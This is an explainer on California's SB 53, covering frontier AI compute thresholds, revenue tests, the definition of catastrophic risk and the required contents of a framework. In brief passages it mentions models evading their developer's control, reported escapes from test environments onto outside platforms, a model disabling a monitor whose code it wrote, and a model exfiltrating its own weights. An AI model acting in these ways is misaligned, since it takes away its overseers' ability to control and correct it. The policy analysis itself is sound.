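# California's SB 53: frontier AI frameworks, transparency reports and risk summaries

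## What is SB 53, and why does it rely on disclosure?

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law about the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It made California the first state with a statute specifically on frontier AI, according to *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington policy group. Every company that trains such a model must publish basic facts about it on release and report serious safety incidents to the state. The largest of these companies must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

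The law works almost entirely by disclosure. A developer has to explain whether and how it deals with catastrophic risk, but the state sets no standard for the answer. The law doesn't require a model to pass a safety test or an official to approve its release. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a briefing for legislators shortly before the final votes, called this approach "very light-touch".

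### Frontier models, training compute and the voluntary policies

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad range of data so that people can adapt it to many tasks. ChatGPT and Claude run on foundation models. Frontier models are the most capable of these at any given time.

To train a model, a developer feeds it data and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the whole process takes. The committee's briefing at one point defines FLOP as operations "per second", which would be a speed, but the law counts the total. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. A single data-center AI chip doing a million billion operations a second would need about 3,000 years to do that many, so developers run thousands of chips in parallel. The bill's author,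 the San Francisco Democrat Scott Wiener, put the cost of training such models at hundreds of millions of dollars in a statement reproduced in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

Legislators measure the computation used to train a model because, so far, more of it has mostly produced more capable models. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, whereas a model's dangers are much harder to estimate in advance. Compute is still a rough proxy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert study on which SB 53 draws, notes that the compute behind the leading models has grown about fourfold a year, while the amount needed to reach any fixed level of performance has been falling.

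Several leading developers were publishing safety policies well before SB 53. A typical policy lists the dangerous abilities the company will test for, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the precautions it will take if a model has them. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy. Companies published these policies partly because their own tests had begun to worry them. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Governments had also asked companies to make safety commitments. The Biden administration and the G7 secured voluntary promises of public reporting, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed commitments on safety testing and safety protocols.

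A company can drop a voluntary policy whenever it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic, the only major developer to back SB 53 publicly, mainly argued that without a legal minimum, competition would reward companies for cutting back on safety work and disclosure. Reporting was also patchy. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they make public, gave them an average of 47% for disclosing risks and 31% for disclosing what they do about those risks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) likewise finds that publishing a framework had become best practice among the major developers, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Much of SB 53 makes compulsory what the more forthcoming companies already did.

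### SB 1047 and the veto

Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, went much further. It passed both houses in August 2024 and covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and the ability to promptly carry out what the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech calls a "full shutdown" of the model. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and could not have released it if that risk was unreasonable. The bill would also have required every covered developer to hire an outside auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2026.

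SB 1047 would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance and set auditing standards, and given the Attorney General a right to see unredacted safety records. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers meant to train a covered model. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the training compute, rising to 30% for repeat offenses. A law like that eventually requires someone to decide which risks are unreasonable, a decision SB 53 avoids.

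Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organizations that had registered opposition. The governor's stated reason was that the bill selected models by size and cost. Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and thought a California-only law might well be warranted if Congress did nothing, provided it rested on "empirical evidence and science".

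The governor's objection about size is hard to reconcile with the law he signed a year later. SB 53 keeps the same 10^26 threshold, drops the training-cost test, and reserves its heavier duties for companies with high revenue, which if anything leaves out more small developers. But it demands less of the companies it covers than the earlier bill did. The best defense of his change of position is probably that a badly drawn boundary does less damage when the companies inside it have to publish a document than when they face heavier duties.

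### "Trust but verify"

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted outside experts. Three of them led the resulting working group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group published a draft in March 2025 and the final California Report on Frontier AI Policy on 17 June. It endorsed no particular bill. It summarized its approach as "trust but verify", which meant relying on developers' knowledge of their technology and having someone independent check their claims.

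If officials act early, they may impose rules that turn out to be useless, but if they wait for solid evidence, it may arrive too late. In the report, Bommasani and colleagues therefore favor policies that generate evidence, such as disclosure. Developers know the most about what their models can do, and they already have much of the information a disclosure law would require, so publishing it costs relatively little. If outsiders can compare companies' safety practices, careless companies stand out, and the hope is that firms will then compete to look better. In constitutional challenges, American courts are also more likely to uphold a law that compels a company to disclose plain facts than one that compels it to state opinions.

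The argument relies heavily on two historical cases. Tobacco companies confirmed the harms of smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty, and much of what they knew became public only through decades of litigation. Researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming quite accurately while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. The working group added that it did not attribute the same motives to AI companies.

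The comparison with tobacco is useful but limited. Independent scientists could count lung cancers, and by the mid-1950s they had strong evidence without the industry's help. Outsiders can't gather similar evidence about AI catastrophes that have not happened. Company test results therefore matter more than tobacco companies' internal memos did, and outsiders have less to check them against.

This is why the report stresses the "verify" half of the slogan. Tobacco companies confused the public even when good evidence was available. Developers can disclose only what they know, and they do not fully understand their own models. Some scholars warn of "transparency washing", in which disclosure replaces real changes in behavior. The working group proposed combining publication with outside evaluators, legal protection for independent researchers, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting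 incidents.

### From the July expansion to the September amendments

Senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, and the Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May. It was then a modest bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced the addition of disclosure duties on 9 July, three weeks after the working group reported. The expanded bill would require the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, and to report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days. The bill's sponsors matched each main provision to passages in the group's report. The bill also included independent audits, starting in 2030.

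Then the bill shrank. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved it 10–0 on 16 July and saw it again on 11 September, after amendments on 2 and 5 September meant to meet opponents' concerns. Going by the committee's list of what had changed in between, legislators:

- dropped the independent audits;
- raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million a year;
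- excluded foundation models below the compute threshold;
- took away the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, and asked the Department of Technology for yearly recommendations instead;
- narrowed several definitions, folding a separate term, "dangerous capabilities", into "catastrophic risk";
- exempted risks from information that is already public in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and losses in the value of equity;
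- turned "safety and security protocols" into frontier AI frameworks with simpler contents, which only large developers owe, and gave smaller developers a lighter transparency report;
- limited some kinds of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm;
- excused false or misleading statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances;
- cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation;
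- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- barred local governments from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk;
- took risk assessments of internally used models out of public disclosure, leaving confidential summaries for the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

The loss of the audits matters most because it removes most of the verification. The report had named "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" as key instruments of transparency. The California Legislature copied that sentence almost word for word into the law's opening findings but left out the third-party evaluations. A large developer must still describe its approach to using outside assessors and disclose how far they were involved with each new model, but the law does not require it to hire any.

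The change to incident reporting has drawn sharp criticism too. The July version required a company to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft could lead to safety risks. The 5 September amendments limited this duty to cases where someone dies or is injured. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that whoever fully controls stolen weights can train the safeguards away, so under the final wording the state may learn of a theft only after the harm that reporting was supposed to prevent. Another change broadened the bill's definition of catastrophic risk by lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Wiener's office described talks with the governor's staff, technology companies, advocates and academics, but would not tell the newspaper who had asked for which edits.

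The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still objected, arguing that the law should apply based on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. The working group's report supported them on this point, cautioning against company-level thresholds and pointing to the small Chinese developer DeepSeek. The Legislature said in its findings that it wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier for now, and that more legislation may be needed if their models become dangerous.

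The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September 2025 by 59 votes to 7, according to the roll call in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Senate, where the bill began, accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day by 29 votes to 8. Some pages mistakenly attribute that second vote to the Assembly. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed its predecessor.

### Who owes what

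Two parts of the law are separate from the disclosure duties. The first protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports of a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law made to the Attorney General, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The second sets up a 14-member consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, preferably within the University of California. This part takes effect only if the Legislature funds it.

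The table lists the remaining duties. "Every developer" means every company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold. "Large developer" means one that also exceeds the revenue threshold.

| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large developer | The public | Continuously; review at least yearly; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
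| Publish a transparency report with basic facts about the model | Every developer | The public | By the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' involvement | Large developer | The public | In the same transparency report |
| Send summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments of internal use | Large developer | Cal OES, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives Cal OES in writing |
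| Report a critical safety incident | Every developer | Cal OES | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Disclose an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Every developer | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | Every developer | Everyone | Always |
| Make no such statement about compliance with its own framework | Large developer | Everyone | Always |
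| Report anonymized information on incidents | Cal OES | Legislature and Governor | Yearly from 1 January 2027 |
| Recommend whether to update the law's key definitions | Department of Technology | Legislature | By 1 January 2027, then yearly |

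## Which companies, models and dangers does the law cover?

Whether a company has any of these duties depends on how much computation it has used to train a model, and the heavier duties also depend on its revenue. The risks it must assess depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk", which is much narrower than the ordinary meaning of the phrase. All of these definitions are in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the section in full.

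### Counting the operations

The law defines three classes of model, each a subset of the one before. An "artificial intelligence model" is any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment, so a spam filter would probably qualify. A "foundation model" is an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations.

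A model that does only one thing, such as predicting the structure of proteins, fails the second step, so the law doesn't cover it however much compute was used to train it. This exclusion could eventually matter for biological risks, but so far it seems to make little difference because nobody is known to have trained such a model at this scale. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the compute behind published models, looked for biology, audio and game-playing models above even 10^25 operations and found none.

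The usual estimate for a language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are essentially the model's weights, and a token is a word or a piece of one. Running each token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those active parameters go into the formula.

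Suppose a developer trains a model with 4×10^11 active parameters on 2×10^13 tokens:

6 × (4×10^11) × (2×10^13) = 4.8×10^25 operations

The law counts the computing used in the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Suppose a developer trains a model with 4.8×10^25 operations. This is just under half the threshold of 10^26, so the model is not yet a frontier model. The developer then improves it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and further training makes the successful behavior more likely. If this takes another 6×10^25 operations, the total is 1.08×10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. A company could therefore release an early version without having to publish a transparency report, keep training it, and then have to publish one for the update.

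The model is only 8% over the threshold, so whether the law covers it depends on whether the developer counts the operations used to produce the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, so if the developer trains once on every attempt, a quarter of the 6×10^25 operations go into producing the attempts. A developer that left them out would arrive at a total of 9.3×10^25 and conclude that the law didn't apply. The law's wording, "computing for" reinforcement learning, seems to include the attempts, but no court or agency is known to have ruled on it.

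Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the leading companies spend a lot of their compute on experiments to test training recipes before they commit to a long run. The law mentions only the original run and later changes to the model, so the compute used in those experiments presumably doesn't count, even though they help make the final model good. It is less clear whether to count the compute used to generate text with one model for training another.

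The count also doesn't adjust for numerical precision. Developers can train faster with shorter, less exact numbers because the same chip can then do more operations per second. Each of these operations still counts as one, whether it uses integers or floating-point numbers.

### From models to companies

A "frontier developer" is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on it to meet the law's threshold. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

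An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner, whether directly or through intermediaries. Gross revenue is revenue from any business, before costs. xAI, which makes the Grok models, has belonged to the same group as the social network X since 2025, so X's advertising revenue counts toward xAI's total. A minority investor's revenue counts only if the investor has control, which the law doesn't define. If a large technology company has provided most of a young lab's funding, whether it controls the lab could determine whether the lab must have a framework.

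The test also applies with a delay, because it uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes a large developer on 1 January 2027. Until then it has only the lighter duties.

### Hard cases

A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors and train one of the most capable models in the world while having no revenue. Because investment doesn't count as revenue, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one. It would still have to publish basic information about its model, as Lawfare notes, but not a framework. This looks like the weakest point of the revenue test, because the test is meant to spare companies that can't afford the paperwork, and a company that can pay for a 10^26-operation training run can afford to write a framework.

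A firm that fine-tunes someone else's open model is probably not covered. If the original developer used 2×10^26 operations and the firm adds 10^22, the resulting model is a frontier model, because the count includes the original run. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing power "the person has used", and this firm has used a ten-thousandth of the threshold. The definition could also be read to count the original developer's total as the firm's own, but that would make thousands of small businesses frontier developers, which is hard to square with the Legislature's stated wish to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

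Under the narrower reading, though, there could be a frontier model that nobody has to report on. In the worked example, this would happen if one company did the first 4.8×10^25 operations and published the weights, and an unrelated company did the 6×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The finished model would exceed the threshold, but neither company would have used enough compute to be a frontier developer. The law adds up the revenue of affiliates but doesn't expressly add up their compute, so two subsidiaries of one group could in principle try to split the training in the same way. A court might well disregard a split that a group had arranged to avoid reporting.

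Distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one, is probably a bigger gap in practice. Training a student with 2×10^10 parameters on 10^13 tokens of its teacher's output takes about 1.2×10^24 operations, a little over 1% of the threshold, and the student may gain much of the teacher's ability. Since the student starts from fresh weights, it isn't naturally a "modification" of the teacher, and the teacher's training compute doesn't count toward it. If one company trained both, it remains a frontier developer because of the teacher, but it doesn't have to publish a transparency report on the student. If the student's developer only had access to the teacher's answers, the law doesn't cover that developer. Cutting parameters out of the large model does modify an existing model, so the smaller version would keep the full compute count.

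The law's definitions don't depend on where a company is based or earns its money, so on paper a Chinese or French developer with enough compute is a frontier developer. Enforcement is harder, because California courts generally presume that state laws don't govern conduct that takes place wholly outside the state. The state's case would be much stronger against a company selling access to Californians than against one that had only posted weights on a website abroad. The problem was still theoretical in mid-2025. Epoch AI estimated 2.5×10^25 operations for ByteDance's Doubao-pro, 3.6×10^25 for the Chinese model GLM-4-Plus and 2.1×10^25 for France's Mistral Large 2, all well below the law's threshold.

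A company becomes a frontier developer on the day it begins a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, so its status depends on internal plans that outsiders can't see. If it is large, it needs a framework from that day. It doesn't need a transparency report until it deploys the model, which roughly means giving outsiders access. A run planned for 9×10^25 operations isn't covered until the company decides to extend it past that threshold. Abandoning a run halfway doesn't obviously undo the company's status, because it has still "initiated the training".

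### Who is over the line?

The law doesn't create a public list of covered companies, and transparency reports don't have to state training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Where a developer has disclosed enough, Epoch AI calculates compute from the numbers of parameters and tokens, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. Otherwise it often estimates compute from benchmark scores, using models of known size to judge how much compute a given score usually takes. When Epoch tested the second method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6×10^24 operations, while the true figure was 1.0×10^24.

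The table shows the five companies that Epoch counts as the leading developers in its compute tracking. All five are well above the revenue threshold, alone or with their affiliates. The estimates come from Epoch's mid-2025 list, except the one for Grok 4.

| Developer | Estimated training compute | Epoch AI's confidence | Above 10^26? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Grok-3: 4.6×10^26; Grok 4: about 5×10^26 | High for Grok-3 | Yes |
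| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: 1.5×10^26, probably between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26 | Speculative | Probably |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5: 6.4×10^25; no figure for o3 or GPT-4.1 | Low for GPT-4.5 | Not on these figures |
| Google | No figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Speculative | Unknown |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth: 5.2×10^25, with training unfinished | High, but preliminary | Not on this figure |

Only xAI has almost certainly crossed the threshold. GPT-4.5 would cross it if its true compute were 1.6 times the estimate, which is within the normal error for such estimates. Most of the table is also more than a year old, and Epoch AI estimated in a September 2026 overview that training compute for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A single large enough training run, at any time, makes a company a frontier developer. OpenAI and Google have very likely done one by now, but public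 estimates don't prove it.

Some recent evidence weighs against simply extrapolating the trend. In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong user backslashN (2026) cited a statement by Anthropic that most of its frontier models had used no more than 10^26 operations, including reinforcement learning, and often considerably fewer. A commenter pointed out that the statement was about most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the company's largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

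If that is right, Anthropic is still a frontier developer because of its largest models. But other Claude models, including some that Anthropic describes as having pushed the frontier of capabilities, may not be "frontier models" under the law, in which case Anthropic owed no transparency report on them. (The compute total under the law could be higher than Anthropic's figure if a model was built on an earlier one and the company counted only the new work.) This mismatch between compute and capability is a more serious problem for the compute threshold than any of the hypothetical cases above. Transformer describes the reverse mismatch in Grok 4, which had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

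A fixed threshold can also become too broad. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data to pass 10^26. Its central projection is about 30 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, with 61 and 528 for 2030 under more cautious and more aggressive assumptions. Most of those models would be well behind the frontier by then. The projection assumes that the largest runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year, so the counts may be lower if developers are now getting better results from smaller runs.

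Brookings also relays a worry that fixed thresholds create a "regulatory cliff". A developer could avoid the law by stopping at 9.9×10^25 operations. Large companies seem to have little reason to do this, since the required documents cost very little compared with a training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars. They would have more reason if the Legislature attached heavier duties to the same threshold.

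### The yearly review of the thresholds

The Legislature expected the thresholds to age. The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations, first due by 1 January 2027, are meant to keep three definitions up to date, so that a "frontier model" is one actually at the frontier, a "frontier developer" is a company that is itself there, and a "large frontier developer" is one with ample resources. The department has to consider:

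- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, aligning with any federal definition as far as the law's purposes allow;
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- whether a company can tell before it starts training or deploying a model that the law will apply;
- how simple it is to work out who is covered;
- whether people outside the company can verify the answer.

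It will be hard to satisfy all of these criteria at once. The current test, based on training compute, gives developers fairly good early warning because they can plan their compute in advance, but outsiders can't verify how much they use. A test based on what a model can do would follow the frontier more closely, and independent evaluators with access could check it. But nobody knows exactly what a model can do before training it, so a company might learn that it was covered only after the fact. Revenue is easy to check for publicly listed companies and much harder for private ones. Requiring developers to disclose their training compute, at least as a range, would be a modest improvement that let outsiders check the existing test without replacing it. However, the department's mandate is to recommend definitions, not new disclosures.

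The California Department of Technology collected comments through an online form and said it would consider only those received before 1 June 2026. The state's register of mandated reports (*Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*) showed no filing as of August 2026, and the department appears to have published no recommendations since. Its recommendations won't change the definitions, which only the Legislature can amend. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, treats the choice of which companies to cover as still open and lists it among the decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

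On 18 November 2026 the Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology, published recommendations for a much stricter law. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), these include baseline standards that the state would set for all AI companies, with mandatory independent testing. The recommendations are separate from the review of the definitions, but they could make that review less important if the Legislature adopts standards that don't depend on the current thresholds. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to start working with legislators on the recommendations in January.

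### What counts as a catastrophic risk?

The yearly review doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk, which much of the law depends on. For example, the law defines a frontier AI framework as a set of documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. A company can therefore leave a danger out of its framework if it doesn't meet the definition of catastrophic risk.

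For a risk to count, all of the following have to be true:

- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- It comes from the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
- That activity would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
- The harm would arise from a single incident.
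- In that incident the model would do at least one of three things: give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

The word "storage" covers models that a company never releases, since thieves could steal the weights. "Materially contribute" means the model needn't be the only or main cause. The natural reading is that deaths and serious injuries are added together, so an incident with 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries is large enough.

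Property can be tangible or intangible, so stolen cryptocurrency, for example, should count. A loss in equity value doesn't, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. An attack on a cloud provider that destroyed $300 million worth of customers' data and took $5 billion off the provider's market value would therefore fall short of the threshold. Income that customers lost during the outage is harder to classify because it isn't obviously damage to property.

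The law excludes three sources of risk. The first is information a model outputs that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The second is lawful activity of the federal government, including military uses, but not the activity of California agencies or foreign governments. The third is harm from a model combined with other software when the model didn't materially contribute. This third exclusion adds little, since the definition already requires a material contribution.

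The law doesn't add up harms from separate incidents. Suppose a model gives bad medical advice and 200 people are seriously hurt over a year in unconnected cases. The total is well above the threshold of 50, but there is no single incident, and bad advice isn't on the law's list of conduct anyway. Fraud is a closer case, because the list includes theft by false pretense. If one unsupervised agent cheated 100,000 people out of $15,000 each in a week, the loss would be $1.5 billion, and a court could reasonably call it a single incident. If thousands of criminals each ran their own scam with the same model, the loss might be just as large, but the scams would be separate incidents, and the criminals' involvement might well count as human oversight. The law doesn't define "incident", so it's unclear how it would treat cases between these two.

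Weapons assistance is the only item on the list that requires neither autonomy nor an escape from control. The law covers a model that guides a novice through growing and spreading a dangerous virus, provided mass casualties are a foreseeable and material risk. "Expert-level" describes the quality of the help, so the person receiving it can be a beginner.

**Information already public.** The law excludes risks from information that is already public in a substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion applies if a model only repeats what is in a published microbiology paper. It almost certainly doesn't apply if the model works out why a user's experiment failed, because that answer isn't published anywhere. A model that combines steps from 40 papers into one clear protocol is a harder case. Every fact in the protocol is public, but not in that form,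 and assembling them is a large part of what an expert would contribute, so the better view is that the exclusion doesn't apply. Because the source can't be a foundation model, a developer also can't excuse its model by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer.

If an agent acting alone broke into a payment network and did $400 million in damage without hurting anyone, its conduct would be on the law's list, but the damage would fall below the $1 billion threshold. But the law defines catastrophic risk by foreseeable harm, so actual losses are only evidence of it. If the same agent could foreseeably have done $1.2 billion in damage, there was a catastrophic risk and the developer should have been assessing it. An attack on hospitals could also qualify through deaths and injuries, with far less property damage.

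The same reasoning applies to models that escape their test environments. The governor's November announcement refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. Such an escape can count as evading the developer's control. Whether it reveals a catastrophic risk depends on how plausibly it could lead to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses.

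The most surprising omission is hacking that a human directs. Suppose a criminal uses a model to find the flaws, write the attack code and choose when to strike, approving each step, and the attack does $2 billion in damage. The law doesn't cover this as a cyberattack, because a human meaningfully oversaw the model. Nor did the model evade control, at least if it stayed within the developer's restrictions, because it followed its user's instructions. Yet the law's opening findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the Legislature's concerns and mention malicious uses as well as malfunctions. Whether the law covers an attack will depend heavily on what counts as "meaningful" oversight. Someone who gives an agent a target and leaves it running overnight is arguably not overseeing it, and more attacks will probably happen this way as agents improve.

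The law also gives no probability at which a risk becomes "material". A developer might think there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its model will help someone cause a pandemic. That risk is enormous when measured by expected deaths, but the developer's lawyers could plausibly call it remote. In practice, the developer is the first to judge whether a risk is material, when it decides which capabilities its framework will treat as dangerous.

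## What must a frontier AI framework contain?

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously ..." a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including how it decides whether a model is dangerous and how it protects the model's weights. The law sets no minimum level of safety for any of the ten, but the company must do what it promises in the framework.

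### The company's own plan becomes binding

The company must write its framework down, so it can't rely on habit or on what a few senior people know. To implement the framework, it needs the staff, tests and procedures that the framework calls for. Publication lets outsiders compare the framework with the company's conduct. The duty to comply matters most when the framework becomes inconvenient. A company could implement its framework for a year, with a working review committee and a full set of tests, then fail to comply by releasing one model against the committee's rules.

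The requirement that developers "comply with" their own frameworks was a late addition. In July 2025, the bill only required them to write, implement and publish their protocols, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under the final law, a company that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*).

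The Legislature chose not to decide how safe a model should be, so the state only has to compare what a company did with what it wrote in its framework. Two companies could therefore release equally dangerous models with equally weak safeguards, and only one would break the law, because only that one had promised stronger safeguards.

Legislators also reduced how much a company has to explain. The July version required a company to describe "in specific detail" matters including its testing procedures and how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments. The final law requires only a description of how the company "approaches" each matter. In its September briefing, the committee took this to mean explaining "whether and how" the company manages catastrophic risk, which suggests that a company can comply by saying it does not.

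That is probably true for a single matter, such as the use of outside assessors, but probably not for all ten. A framework by definition consists of documented protocols, so a company that published a document without any would be liable for failing to publish a framework. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the full text of the act, also requires courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes. One of the act's findings is that safety will depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but a finding doesn't impose a duty.

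### The ten matters

The table groups the ten matters by subject, so the order differs from the law's.

| Matter | The company must describe how it approaches | The company chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability thresholds | Defining thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them | Which capabilities to test for, how high to set each threshold, whether to have several tiers |
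| Mitigations | Applying safeguards based on the results of those assessments | Which safeguards to use and how strong to make them |
| Decisions to deploy or use internally | Reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company | Who decides, and which results, if any, block a release |
| Outside assessment | Using third parties to assess risks and the effectiveness of safeguards | Whom to hire, when, with how much access, and probably whether to hire anyone |
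| Security of model weights | Protecting unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders | Which attackers to defend against, and how well |
| Incident response | Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | How to monitor for them, and what to do beyond the reports the law requires |
| Governance | Setting up internal practices to make sure that all these processes happen | Who is responsible, and how independent that person is of the product teams |
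| Standards | Incorporating national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices | Which ones to use, and how closely to follow them |
| Updates | Revisiting the framework, including what triggers an update and when a modified model needs a new transparency report | The triggers, and the test for a "substantial" modification |
| Risk from internal use | Assessing and managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight | Which tests and monitoring to use, and what the models may do |

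Most of the plan depends on its capability thresholds, which describe dangerous abilities that trigger further steps when a model reaches them. Since the law ties safeguards to the results of the assessments, a company that sets its thresholds very high may never have to apply its stronger safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), existing frameworks mostly concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber capabilities, and autonomous behavior by models. These areas are close to the law's list of dangerous conduct. The law doesn't expressly require a threshold for each item, but a framework without one for evading human control, for example, would have an obvious gap.

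The law requires a company to describe how it reviews assessments and safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and how it manages catastrophic risk from any internal use. A small team trying out a half-trained model might therefore not need a formal review, though the company's general approach to internal risk should still cover it. The law doesn't define "extensively", so each company can decide what counts. It makes sense to treat internal use separately because a model can be dangerous before any customer has used it. For example, if a company lets a model write the code for the system that monitors it, the model might be able to disable the monitoring.

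The security duty covers only "unreleased" weights, since weights that anyone can download are no longer secret. It applies to theft and tampering by either employees or hackers. A model that copied its own weights to an outside server is not obviously an internal or external "party", but the company would have to address that danger under the internal-use requirement anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of how well AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments, which found them least committed to securing weights.

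In July the committee wanted developers to disclose, as part of incident response, whether they could still shut down a model under their control if a critical incident occurred. The final law doesn't require a company to have that ability or to disclose whether it does. Companies can also decide when a model is "substantially modified", so they largely determine when an update calls for a new transparency report.

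### One threshold, from definition to release

Suppose a company called Alder worries that its next model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Its framework defines a model as "high-risk" for biology if access to it raises by at least 20 percentage points the share of novices who can write a workable plan for producing a dangerous virus. Alder chose both the number and the idea of testing people on written plans, because the law doesn't specify either.

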